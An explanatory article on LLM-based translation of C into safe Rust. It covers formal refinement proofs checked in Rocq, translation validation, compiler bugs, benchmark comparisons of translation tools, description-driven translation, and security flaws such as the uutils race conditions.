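Beh(Rust in LLVM IR) ⊆ Beh(C in LLVM IR)

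The output of a correct compiler refines its source, so if both compilers are correct, the result extends to the code that people write and run:

Beh(Rust machine code) ⊆ Beh(Rust in LLVM IR) ⊆ Beh(C in LLVM IR) ⊆ Beh(C source)

### A proof for one small function

The paper's main example is a function that checks whether a list contains the same number twice. Here is the C version, with one variable renamed:

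```
bool has_duplicate(const int *a, size_t n) {
    int copy[n];
    memcpy(copy, a, sizeof copy);
    sort(copy, copy + n);
    for (size_t i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (copy[i] == copy[i - 1])
            return true;
    return false;
}
```

And the Rust version:

```
pub fn has_duplicate(a: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut copy = a.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
    copy.windows(2).any(|w| w[0] == w[1])
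}
```

The C and Rust functions both copy the list, sort the copy and look for equal neighbours. Given 3, 1, 3, both sort the copy into 1, 3, 3 and return true, but this test shows only that they agree on this list. The proof steps through both programs side by side on an unknown list v of length n, and establishes a relation between their states at each step.

| Step | C | Rust | What the proof must show |
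|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `a` and `n` | `a` | Both inputs represent the same list v |
| Copy | `memcpy` | `to_vec` | Both copies hold v |
| Sort | `sort(copy, copy + n)` | `copy.sort()` | Both copies hold v in sorted order |
| One round of the loop | Compares `copy[i]` with `copy[i - 1]` | Compares `w[0]` with `w[1]` | Both return the same answer, or both go on to the next pair |
| Return | Releases the copy | Releases the copy | The answers are equal, and the caller's two lists still match |

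The loop takes the most thought. Rust's `windows` and `any` have no visible loop, but rustc expands them into one. The compiled C loop counts up with an index i, starting at 1. The compiled Rust loop counts down the number of elements left, k, starting at n. The relation between them is

i + k = n + 1

At the start, i is 1 and k is n, so the relation i + k = n + 1 holds. In each round, both programs compare the same two neighbours. If these are equal, both return true. Otherwise i goes up by one and k goes down by one, so the relation still holds. The C program runs out of pairs when i reaches n, and the Rust program when k reaches 1. Because of the relation, both run out in the same round and return false. For the list 3, 1, 3, the values of i and k are 1 and 3 in the first round and 2 and 2 in the second.

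This reasoning works for any round, so it covers lists of every length without running the loop. If the list has fewer than two elements, neither loop starts and both functions return false.

If the model had instead written `copy.windows(2).skip(1)`, Rust would start with the second pair while C started with the first, so the proof step for the loop would fail. For the list 3, 3, C would return true and Rust would return false.

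Very long lists need no special treatment in the proof. The C version puts its copy on the stack, and a copy too big for the stack causes undefined behaviour. Any behaviour of the Rust version is then acceptable, so there is nothing more to prove in that case.

### What the agents do and what checks them

R2C2 uses two agents. The first decides which arguments correspond and what they represent, for example that C's `a` and `n` together represent the same list as Rust's `a`. The second writes the proof for the steps in the table. The researchers have already proved everything that is the same for all translations, including the general rules for relating two loops.

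The second agent writes its proof for Rocq, a *proof assistant*, or program that checks formal proofs. Rocq's core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The agent can't edit the theorem, and R2C2 rejects any proof that adds an unproved assumption. If a proof fails, the agent revises it, so a plausible but false argument wastes some time but does no other harm.

When the agent concludes that the theorem is false, it has to propose an input on which the two programs differ, and R2C2 runs both to check. It runs the C program in an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour, because a difference that appears only after undefined behaviour doesn't count.

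### Results for 519 programs

The C programs averaged 13.3 lines, and the longest had 154. Most were short algorithms with loops over numbers, text or tables. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol translated them into safe Rust, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the proofs.

| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 |
| Genuine difference found | 3 |
| Difference only where the C source has undefined behaviour | 23 |
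| No result | 7 |

One of the three genuine differences appears only with a string of 4,294,967,299 characters. The C program stores the length in an `int`, which truncates it to 3, and then copies three characters. The Rust program also truncates the length to 3 but goes through the whole string, so it goes past the end of its array and stops with an error. A fuzzer would almost never try a string that long.

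The other two differences appear only when the computer runs out of memory. C's `calloc` then returns a null pointer, which the program can check for, whereas Rust's `vec!` stops the program. Kim and colleagues accept that many people would call these two translations correct.

The 23 false alarms come from comparing the compiled programs. In 20 of them, a signed number overflows, as in `sum + 1` when `sum` is at its maximum. The C standard leaves the result undefined, so the Rust program may stop with an error. But Clang often produces an ordinary addition that wraps around, which gives the compiled C program a definite result that the Rust version doesn't match. An owner whose program relies on wraparound might still want to see these reports. A false alarm also doesn't mean that the translation is correct, because R2C2 hasn't proved that either.

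Checking a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, excluding the seven without a result. Half took 13 minutes or less. The most expensive contained three nested loops, took 5.6 hours and cost $44.31.

### The generate-and-check argument

R2C2 takes no account of how GPT-6 Sol produced the Rust code. Suppose that check(S, T) succeeds only if the translation T really refines the source S. Then the procedure

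translate(S) = T if check(S, T) succeeds, and an error otherwise

never returns a wrong translation. Nothing in this argument depends on where T came from, so the translator may be careless, random or wrong most of the time. Leroy sets out the same construction for compilers and concludes that an unverified compiler with a verified checker gives guarantees as strong as a verified compiler's.

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking every run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler correct in advance. Such a proof is very hard and has to be redone after even a small change to the compiler, which discourages improvements. The case for checking each translation is even stronger for LLMs, because nobody knows how to prove that a model always translates correctly, and developers replace their models every few months.

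Their system translated SIGNAL, a language for programs that react continuously to their surroundings, into C. An analyser compared the two programs and produced either a proof that they matched or an example where they behaved differently. A separate checker then checked the proof. The researchers kept this checker so simple that a person could almost verify it by reading. R2C2 has the same parts, with an AI agent as the analyser and Rocq as the checker.

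*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to the GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each stage of compilation. This gets harder the more a compiler rearranges the program. The lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers* describe a later project that checked the GNU compiler's output for seL4, an operating system kernel of 9,500 lines. The project validated almost all of it in an hour with light optimisation, but about 55% in four and a half hours with heavier optimisation. An LLM can rearrange a program more freely than any compiler, so Kim and colleagues used an AI agent instead of fixed rules to search for a proof.

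If a translator is right with probability q on each independent attempt, it needs 1/q attempts on average, so a model that is right a quarter of the time needs four. The same applies to writing proofs. On seven programs of medium difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper, weaker GPT-6.1 Terra both completed every proof, but Terra took 85 minutes and $12.67 per proof, compared with 42 minutes and $5.73 for Sol.

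A language model's attempts are not independent, though, as the identical answers for the increment function showed. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the procedure rejects every attempt and never returns a translation. Giving the model an error message about the failed attempt can help it avoid repeating the mistake.

Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, measured how much retrying helps. Their tool compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and converts this into Rust by fixed rules. The result is almost unreadable, but it serves as a reference. A language model writes a readable version, and the tool compares the two in three stages:

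1. It tries random inputs.
2. It examines all inputs at once, but only for a limited number of rounds of each loop.
3. It extends the limit until it covers every possible round.

With one attempt per program, Claude 2, a model from 2023, passed the first stage for 49 of 520 C programs and the second for six. With up to 20 attempts and automatic repair of compile errors, 195 programs passed the first stage and 29 passed the second. When the prompt also included the inputs on which earlier attempts had failed, 209 passed the first stage, still fewer than half, and 193 passed the second. Eniser's team had found that such inputs helped little, so their value probably depends on the kind of check that produces them.

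### Bugs in ordinary compilers

Conventional translators also make mistakes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presented Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour, so each program has exactly one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, 79 of them in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. One version of GCC got this function wrong:

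```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, since 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled program returned 1. The GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux had this bug, though the standard version did not.

These results don't show that compilers are as unreliable as LLMs, since Csmith deliberately generates unusual code and programmers rarely meet such bugs in ordinary work. But they do weaken the simple contrast between reliable rules and unreliable models. R2C2 also depends on two conventional compilers. If Clang miscompiles the C program, the proof applies to the compiled version and not to the original source.

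CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. The researchers ran Csmith on it for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code from its middle stages, where the other compilers had many bugs. They did find errors at the edges of what the proof covered, including six in the part that first reads the C code, which nobody had verified at the time. For example, CompCert compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0 instead of 1.

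Two more came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the description didn't include this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that didn't fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described. The assembler, which turns these instructions into machine code, rejected the faulty ones.

CompCert's developers extended the proof to cover more of the first stage, partly because of these reports. CompCert also uses the generate-and-check method for some optimisations. Unproved code rearranges the instructions, and a checker that has been proved correct verifies the result.

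### Loops, pointers and program size

Loops are the main difficulty for automatic checkers. VERT's third stage, the only one that covers every iteration of every loop, succeeded for 15 of the 520 C programs. Each stage was limited to 120 seconds, and 86% of the programs the checker failed to verify contained a loop over their input. R2C2 avoids this problem by proving a relation for one iteration, but the agent has to find the relation, and programs with more loops generally take longer.

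Kim and colleagues ran VERT and RustAssure on their own 519 translations. RustAssure, a 2025 tool, follows the C and Rust programs using symbols in place of actual numbers.

| | R2C2 | VERT | RustAssure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved, or no difference found | 486 | 158 | 147 |
| Difference reported | 26 | 132 | 74 |
| No result | 7 | 229 | 298 |

The first row makes the older tools look better than they are, because their approval covers only some inputs or a limited number of loop iterations. Their reports of differences are also unreliable. VERT reported 120 differences in translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none was genuine. In 65 of those cases, VERT had given the function impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length.

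Programs with pointers are harder still. Of 14 such programs taken from real C projects, VERT's translations of seven passed the random tests and two passed the second stage. The VERT team then tried to prove five of the others by hand and succeeded with three. One of these was a 15-line function that reads a whole number from text, and its proof needed 92 lines of specification and supporting proof code. R2C2's agents now do this kind of work, but the tool can't handle records that point to others of the same type, as in linked lists and trees, which caused four of its seven failures. The other three involved an optional string as a return value, a function defined inside another, and an LLVM feature missing from the tool's definition of the language.

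The largest program that R2C2 has checked is QOI, an image compression library of 312 lines. Proving its reading function took 12.6 hours and its writing function 7.0. At the same rate per line, a program as large as Bun would need about 34,000 hours, or roughly three weeks with 64 agents working at once. It would probably take much longer, because large programs have more complicated functions and more connections between them. Bun also runs code from a C++ engine and deals with files and networks, which R2C2 barely supports. For QOI, both versions had to open, read and close files in the same sequence, so a correct translation that read a file in one step instead of several would have failed the check.

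### External libraries

A proof about a program needs a description of every library function the program calls. R2C2 has descriptions of 25 C functions and 49 Rust functions, chosen to suit the test programs. The description of `sort`, for instance, is that the list afterwards contains the same elements in sorted order. The researchers proved that their C descriptions match their own models of the functions, but they assumed that the Rust descriptions are right. If one is wrong, Rocq may accept a proof that doesn't hold for the real function.

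Real programs use far more library code than this. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, the February 2026 work on translating Go into Rust, covers six small projects. One is a 51-line extract from the encryption tool age. The extract and the library functions it calls total 4,103 lines.

The first problem in that study was getting the code to compile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, often called Rust functions that don't exist or left out the lines needed to import real ones. Without help, none of its translations of functions that used external libraries compiled. The researchers then searched each library's documentation and gave the model likely matches with the exact import lines. With this help, every function in five projects compiled and agreed with the original in tests. In another project, age, 75% compiled. The study reports that 80% agreed with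 the original, which is impossible if both figures count the same functions, because code has to compile before it can be tested.

Comparing the results was the second problem. An encryption key in Go and one in Rust may be the same key, but each library hides how it stores the key. The system therefore has a model write converters that use only the libraries' public functions, for example to export a key from Go in a standard format and import it in Rust. It checks that a value v survives the journey in both directions:

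back(forth(v)) = v

Like the comparison of the functions themselves, this check uses only values from the project's own tests. The study therefore handles libraries that R2C2 can't, but its evidence is much weaker than a proof.

### Mistakes in what is proved

A valid proof can leave out properties that matter. R2C2's theorem doesn't cover running time, so a Rust version of `has_duplicate` that compared every pair would refine the C version just as well. For a list of a million different numbers, it would make about 500 billion comparisons, whereas sorting the list first takes roughly 20 million. The theorem also doesn't cover memory use, except when a program runs out of memory. An owner who cares about speed, or about timing leaks in cryptographic code, has to check those separately.

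People also choose which inputs the theorem covers. Kim and colleagues restrict the inputs by hand for each program, for example by assuming that a list is never empty. If the real program sometimes receives an empty list, the Rust version could crash on it despite a valid proof. The theorem also includes the first agent's matching of arguments. A wrong match will usually make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but a person should still check the matching.

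Finally, the checker relies on software that nobody has proved correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the widely used compression library zlib that its developers had verified with Lean, another proof assistant. The fuzzer found a write past the end of a block of memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the support code that the program needs to run, which the proof didn't cover. R2C2 similarly relies on its own definition of LLVM IR, the software that reads LLVM files, and Rocq's core. Fuzzing the finished Rust program is still worthwhile, because it tests the compiler, the libraries and the runtime along with the translation.

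## C programs translated into safe Rust, where some behaviour should change

Proofs of refinement don't specify what the Rust program should do on inputs where the C program's behaviour is undefined, yet those inputs are often why the owner wants Rust. The strongest case for imprecision in code translation is that departing from the C source can remove memory errors that an exact copy would keep.

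### An out-of-bounds write

This C function stores a player's score in a list:

```
void set_score(int *scores, int i, int value) {
    scores[i] = value;
}
```

If the list has room for ten scores, the valid positions are 0 to 9. With i = 10, the function overwrites whatever comes next in memory, perhaps a flag that marks a player as an administrator. C2Rust, the rule-based transpiler, turns the function into something like this:

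```
pub unsafe extern "C" fn set_score(
    mut scores: *mut libc::c_int,
    mut i: libc::c_int,
    mut value: libc::c_int,
) {
    *scores.offset(i as isize) = value;
}
```

Here `*mut` marks a *raw pointer*, a bare memory address whose use the Rust compiler doesn't check. An experienced Rust programmer, or a model asked for idiomatic code, might write this instead:

```
pub fn set_score(scores: &mut [i32], i: usize, value: i32)
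    -> Result<(), OutOfRange>
{
    let slot = scores.get_mut(i).ok_or(OutOfRange)?;
    *slot = value;
    Ok(())
}
```

The type `&mut [i32]` is a *slice*, which includes the length of the list, so `get_mut` can check whether position i exists. The table also includes a shorter safe version that uses plain indexing.

| Version | i = 3 | i = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| C | Stores the score | Overwrites other memory |
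| C2Rust | Stores the score | Overwrites other memory |
| Safe Rust with `get_mut` | Stores the score | Returns an error and changes nothing |
| Safe Rust with `scores[i] = value` | Stores the score | Stops the program |

The C standard permits all of these results for i = 10. A game server should probably reject the bad request and carry on, while a program about to overwrite a customer's records may do better to stop. Nothing in the C function shows which kind of program it belongs to.

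The safe versions also rule out a use of negative indices that C defines. A C caller may pass the address of the sixth score with i = −1 to reach the fifth, but a `usize` can't be negative, and a slice that starts at the sixth score doesn't include the fifth. If any caller uses a negative index this way, the translator has to change that caller too, or a correct program stops working.

### C2Rust and language models compared

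Several recent systems combine the two kinds of translator. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from C2Rust's output and has GPT-4o make it safer one function at a time. The model writes a safe version of the function and a small wrapper that still accepts raw pointers, so the rest of the program can call it as before. If the whole program then fails to compile or fails a test, the system restores the old function. Later steps remove most of the wrappers, and an agent works on problems that span several files, such as global variables.

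The researchers tried this on 15 programs with 197,706 lines of code. The table shows their combined results and includes C2SaferRust, an earlier system that also uses a model to improve C2Rust's output. Clippy is Rust's official style checker, and its warnings give a rough measure of how idiomatic the code is.

| | C2Rust | C2SaferRust | ENCRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of unsafe code | 138,169 | 106,159 | 85,914 |
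| Uses of a raw pointer to reach memory | 17,648 | 12,296 | 6,218 |
| Clippy warnings | 10,125 | 9,121 | 7,948 |
| Tests passed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ENCRUST removed 38% of the unsafe lines without failing a test. A fourth system, EvoC2Rust, had the model translate whole projects without C2Rust's output to fall back on, and none of its translations compiled.

The perfect test results are weaker evidence than they look. The tests ran only 945 of the 2,366 functions, or 40%. For the eight libraries among the programs, Sim and colleagues generated test inputs with a fuzzer and discarded any that crashed the C version, which was reasonable because they needed a stable result to compare against. But a crash in C often indicates a memory error, so the tests left out many inputs on which a safe translation should behave differently.

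A newer model with more freedom can remove far more unsafe code. *SpeC2Rust* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate eight C projects, including the command-line tools `cat`, `pwd` and `which`. Its translations had no unsafe lines and passed all the original tests, whereas between 51% and 92% of C2Rust's code for the same projects was unsafe.

The Rust versions were also much shorter. The C project for `pwd`, a tool that prints the name of the current folder, has 25,790 lines, and the Rust version has 2,134. Rust's standard library probably replaces much of the supporting C code. But `pwd` came with only two test cases, too few to show whether the translation lost anything important.

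### How translation affects speed

Even a translation that preserves every result can be slower than the original. In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of C code and its C2Rust translation on 19 operations from eight projects, such as compressing or decompressing a file. The Rust version was more than 3% slower on 12 operations, and more than 25% slower on eight of those 12.

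The effect varied widely within a single project. In xxHash, which calculates checksums, one method ran at the same speed as in C and another took 62.2% longer.

Some of the lost time goes on safety checks. C2Rust's code isn't quite as unchecked as the `set_score` example suggests. If the C source declares an array with a fixed size, C2Rust can use ordinary Rust indexing, which checks the position. The compression program bzip2 has a loop that uses the position

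i × 16 + j, where i and j are both at most 15

The largest possible position is 15 × 16 + 15 = 255, and the array has 256 places, so the check can never fail. But the translated code is too tangled for the compiler to prove this, so it leaves the check in. Decompression took 15.5% longer in Rust.

A programmer can often remove a bounds check safely by looping over a slice of known length, because the compiler can then prove that every index is valid. Disabling the check by hand would be just as fast, but a mistake in the index arithmetic could then cause an out-of-bounds write, as in C.

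The researchers turned nine common causes of slowness into rules for GPT-5.4, which then rewrote C2Rust's output for 12 other projects. Their tool, PERFR, keeps a rewrite only if the program still gives the same outputs on generated inputs and runs faster when timed. For comparison, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 30 minutes per project with the same model but without the rules. The table shows the difference in running time from the original C for four of the 41 operations tested.

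| Operation | C2Rust | Codex | PERFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a web server's response | +294.8% | +235.3% | +12.3% |
| Decoding aptX audio | +15.5% | Wrong output | −1.9% |
| Decompressing LZ4 data | +9.8% | +17.5% | +6.9% |
| Calculating checksums in miniz | +16.7% | +16.7% | −66.0% |

PERFR made 40 of the 41 operations faster than C2Rust's version, and 18 were faster than the original C. Codex changed the output of four operations despite instructions to preserve behaviour. PERFR also rejected every rewrite that failed its checks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

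These results describe rule-based translations that a model then improved, so they don't measure how fast a model's own translation from C would be. Google's Rust version of giflib ran about as fast as the C version, and Bun became slightly faster when it moved from Zig to Rust. A model that translates freely may choose a different algorithm, which can change the speed far more than a few extra checks would.

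### From code to prose and back to code

One way to give a model more freedom is to hide the source code while it writes the translation. A model first describes the program in English, and then a model writes the new program from that description. The translation can't copy C idioms, because the description doesn't contain them. It also can't preserve any details that the description omits, and English descriptions leave many details unspecified.

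*Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models* (Saha, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on translating short programs in five languages. On average, 76.9% of translations were correct when the model received only the source code, 75.2% with both the code and a description, and 64.8% with only the description. Adding the description to the code improved results when the source language was Python or C++, but not on average.

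Descriptions of the programs helped GPT-4 translate some of them correctly. One program adds up the digits of a number and counts the first digit of a negative number as negative, so −512 gives −5 + 1 + 2 = −2. Working from the code alone, GPT-4 calculated −5 + 12 = 7. Given a description that stated the rule, it translated the program correctly.

The descriptions in this study were line-by-line pseudocode, which follows the source so closely that it gives the model little freedom. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions that leave more freedom. They asked GPT-5.2 to state what each of 300 C programs guarantees rather than how it works, and told it not to mention variable names, library functions or exact input formats.

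One of the programs shows what such a description can lose. It calculates the cube root of a number q by starting from a guess p and improving it repeatedly with this formula:

x = p − (p³ − q) / (3p²)

The C program starts from p = q/2. The description included the term "iterative method" but not the starting guess, so the Rust version started from 1. Suppose q is 8 and both programs stop once x³ is within 0.00008 of 8.

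| Step | Starting from 4 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.833333 | 3.333333 |
| 2 | 2.221069 | 2.462222 |
| 3 | 2.021274 | 2.081341 |
| 4 | 2.000223 | 2.003137 |
| 5 | 2.000000 | 2.000005 |

Both answers are close enough to satisfy the description, but the programs print different text, so the Rust version fails a test that expects the C program's exact output. The description also mentioned a "designated termination value" but omitted that this value is −1, so a programmer couldn't have written a working replacement from it either.

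To find such gaps, the researchers had the model write a new C program from each description and ran the original program's tests on it. If a test failed, the model looked for what was missing from the description and revised it, up to three times. The revised description of the cube-root program includes the starting guess and the full formula, which makes it more accurate but also closer to a restatement of the C program in words.

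The table compares the three translation settings. The first results column gives the number of programs, out of 300, that passed every test within three attempts. The next three columns cover the 285 programs that passed in all three settings.

| What the model received | Passed every test | Unsafe blocks | Style warnings | Replaced the algorithm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C code | 296 | 82 | 1,084 | 1.7% | $4.34 |
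| Tested description | 286 | 14 | 456 | 90.7% | $17.29 |
| Both | 295 | 22 | 842 | 67.6% | $17.18 |

When the model had only untested descriptions, 259 programs passed, fewer than when it had only the source code. Adding descriptions to the source code made the Rust safer and more idiomatic but not more correct, since 295 and 296 are practically the same result. The figures for tested descriptions may be a little too high, because the same tests were used to revise the descriptions and to judge the translations.

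The second-to-last column shows how much freedom the descriptions gave the model. When it was given only the C code, it nearly always kept the C program's algorithm, and it kept the variable names in 98% of programs. In some programs it deliberately reproduced C's wraparound on overflow, the detail that three leading models missed in the one-line increment function. When it was given only a description, it often replaced a handwritten sorting loop with Rust's standard sort, or a handwritten square root with `.sqrt()`. These replacements are usually better code, but a standard square root can differ from a handwritten one in the last digits, which matters to anyone who compares outputs exactly.

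### Descriptions of whole projects

Descriptions may help more with a large program, because a model can't easily work with all of its code at once. SpeC2Rust divides a project into modules and documents each module's purpose, its connections to the others and the work to do. Its agents translate mainly from these documents but can look up the C code when needed. When Yao and colleagues removed the step that writes the documents, seven of the eight translations still compiled, but the average share of tests passed fell from 100% to 25%.

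Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, also translate with documentation beside the source. Their system, RustPrint, then documents the new Rust program and compares this with the C program's documentation to find missing features. On eight projects of 11,000 to 84,000 lines, its translations passed 95.2% of tests with the open model Kimi K2, compared with 79.9% for Claude Code. The two systems wrote the Rust versions of the tests themselves, so this is a less independent check than a hidden test suite. The researchers note that comparing documentation can miss mistakes in unusual cases, which then appear only when the program runs.

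The agents in all these larger systems can consult the source code, so the results support using prose to plan the work but not to replace the program.

### Memory errors that disappear

Known security holes directly test whether translation into safe Rust removes the faults it should. *Interpreters*, programs that run code written in another language, are a good case because they often process code from strangers. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) took inputs that exploit known flaws in C interpreters and ran them on the Rust translations.

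After translation, none of the memory errors allowed an input to corrupt memory. The Rust program handled some inputs normally and produced a clean error message for others. On the rest, it ran out of memory or stack space and stopped, so an attacker could still interrupt the service but could no longer take control of it through that fault. Two flaws remained in full because they let an attacker make the interpreter call itself until the stack is full, and Rust's stack is also limited.

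A redesign can remove one fault and add a milder one. The C interpreter mujs has a *garbage collector*, which periodically searches for objects that the program no longer uses. The Rust translation instead counts the references to each object and frees it when the count reaches zero. This removed a class of collector errors. But if two objects refer to each other, neither count reaches zero, so the program never frees them. This leak hardly matters for a script that runs for a second, but a server that runs such scripts for months could slowly fill its memory.

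### Security flaws that Rust's compiler doesn't catch

A translation can also lose a check unrelated to memory safety. Suppose a C web server rejects any file name that contains `..`, to keep visitors inside the public folder. If a model omits that check, the Rust server is still memory-safe, but it will send private files to a visitor who requests them. Ordinary tests will still pass because they request only public files.

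*When Code Crosses Borders* (2025) examines such flaws in translations of whole files and separates those the translation introduces from those it preserves. This distinction makes sense because the two kinds need different remedies. Introduced flaws are translation errors, but a preserved flaw may result from translating faithfully, so telling the model to follow the source more closely won't remove it.

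Flaw counts before and after translation are hard to compare. If a detector finds 60 flaws in the original programs and 50 in the translations, the model may have removed ten, or the detector may be worse at finding flaws in the new language. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the security of AI coding tools, says that nobody had systematically measured how LLM translation affects security. Its own experiment uses two code-scanning tools and an LLM as detectors, and also runs the LLM on the untranslated code to provide a baseline for the translations.

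The Rust versions of Ubuntu's basic command-line tools, called uutils, show which flaws can remain in a program that people wrote in Rust from the start. They do jobs such as copying, moving and deleting files, and they reimplement the older GNU tools, which are written in C. Endler, in *44 CVEs in uutils*, describes the people who wrote them as experienced developers. Because people wrote uutils, its flaws don't measure how often language models make mistakes.

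Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, found serious concerns in its own review and then hired the security firm Zellic, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. Funk (2026) reports in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that Zellic found 113 issues, 44 of which received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. According to Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026), the first round covered the most sensitive tools and produced 73 of the findings, seven of them critical. Neither Rust's compiler nor two common checking tools, one of them Clippy, had caught any of the 44 flaws.

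Some of the flaws were *race conditions*, in which an attacker changes something between a program's check and its next action. Here is how one could work when an administrator deletes a folder:

1. The program checks that `/tmp/job` is an ordinary folder.
2. The attacker replaces `/tmp/job` with a link to `/home/ana`.
3. The program deletes everything in `/tmp/job`, which now means Ana's files.

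No step breaks a memory rule, so Rust's compiler accepts the code. A program can avoid the problem by opening the folder once and working through that open connection, so that replacing the name has no effect. The Rust tools contain this protection, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026) explains that the developers had mistakenly limited it to Linux, so it didn't work on macOS or FreeBSD. Canonical says most of the issues have been fixed, but Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of race conditions.

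Protections of this kind are easy to lose when a program is translated from a prose description. "Deletes a folder and everything in it" describes both the careful program and the careless one, and a normal test can't tell them apart because nobody replaces the folder during the test. The C code contains the protection, though a model may treat it as needless complication. A model translating code that handles other people's files should therefore be given the source as well as a description.

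### When a change counts as deliberate

If a translation may depart from its source to serve the program's purpose, a developer could use that purpose to excuse almost any mistake. Yao and colleagues' work on `pwd` shows how easily this can happen. The C code normally gets the current folder's path from the operating system. If that fails, for example because the path is too long, a backup function climbs one folder at a time to the top and works out each folder's name by comparing identification numbers.

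SmartC2Rust, another LLM-based translator, replaced the backup function with a simple request to the operating system, and its translation passed the tests. The backup function existed for the occasions when that request doesn't work. Although one could argue that the purpose of `pwd` is to print the current folder and that the new code does so more simply, the translation removed this fallback without anyone having decided to give it up.

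Yao and colleagues present SpeC2Rust's version as a success because it keeps the climb. However, the first line of the code they print gets the current folder from the operating system, so that the program can return there at the end. If the program can't get the folder, it stops with an error. The climb was written for that situation, so it apparently would never start when it is needed. The two test cases didn't reveal this.

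The best protection against such excuses is to write down the intended changes before comparing the programs. Let E be the set of inputs on which the owner wants different behaviour, and N(x) the new behaviour for each of them. With the earlier notation, where S is the source, T the translation and D the permitted inputs, the translation is correct if

O(T(x)) = O(S(x)) for every x in D that is not in E

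O(T(x)) = N(x) for every x in E

For `set_score`, E contains every call with a position outside the list, and N(x) is an error that leaves the scores alone. (The C program's behaviour is undefined there, so D has to include these calls even though the C program can't handle them.) The second line needs tests of its own, because the old program can't supply the expected result:

```
let mut scores = [0; 10];
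assert!(set_score(&mut scores, 10, 7).is_err());
assert_eq!(scores, [0; 10]);
```

If developers can add an input to E whenever the programs disagree, every translation passes and the definition is useless. But some additions have to be allowed after translation starts. Google found two faults in giflib only by comparing its C and Rust versions, and it would have made no sense to copy those faults into the Rust just because nobody had listed them in advance. A late addition is reasonable if someone other than the translator approves it, gives a reason that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, and adds a test.

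*Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea to translation from C++. Before writing any Rust, the system lists what the new program must preserve, including responses to errors and effects on files and other resources, and keeps this list separate from the Rust program's design. On seven projects, its translations passed 91.9% of tests, compared with 69.5% for Claude Code with the same model. Most of the improvement came from a later step that checks the Rust against the list and the original code. The list was therefore useful mainly because the system enforced it, and a list of intended changes would need the same enforcement.

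A well-chosen change can still harm users who depend on the old fault. Suppose a club with eleven players has used the C program for years. The eleventh score goes past the end of the list, but the memory there is unused, so the program always reads the score back correctly. The safe translation rejects that score, so it goes missing even though the owner listed the change in advance and the tests pass. Neither program has a list with room for eleven scores, which the club needs. The owner could discover this before anyone loses a score by trying out the translation while the old program is still in use and recording every new error.
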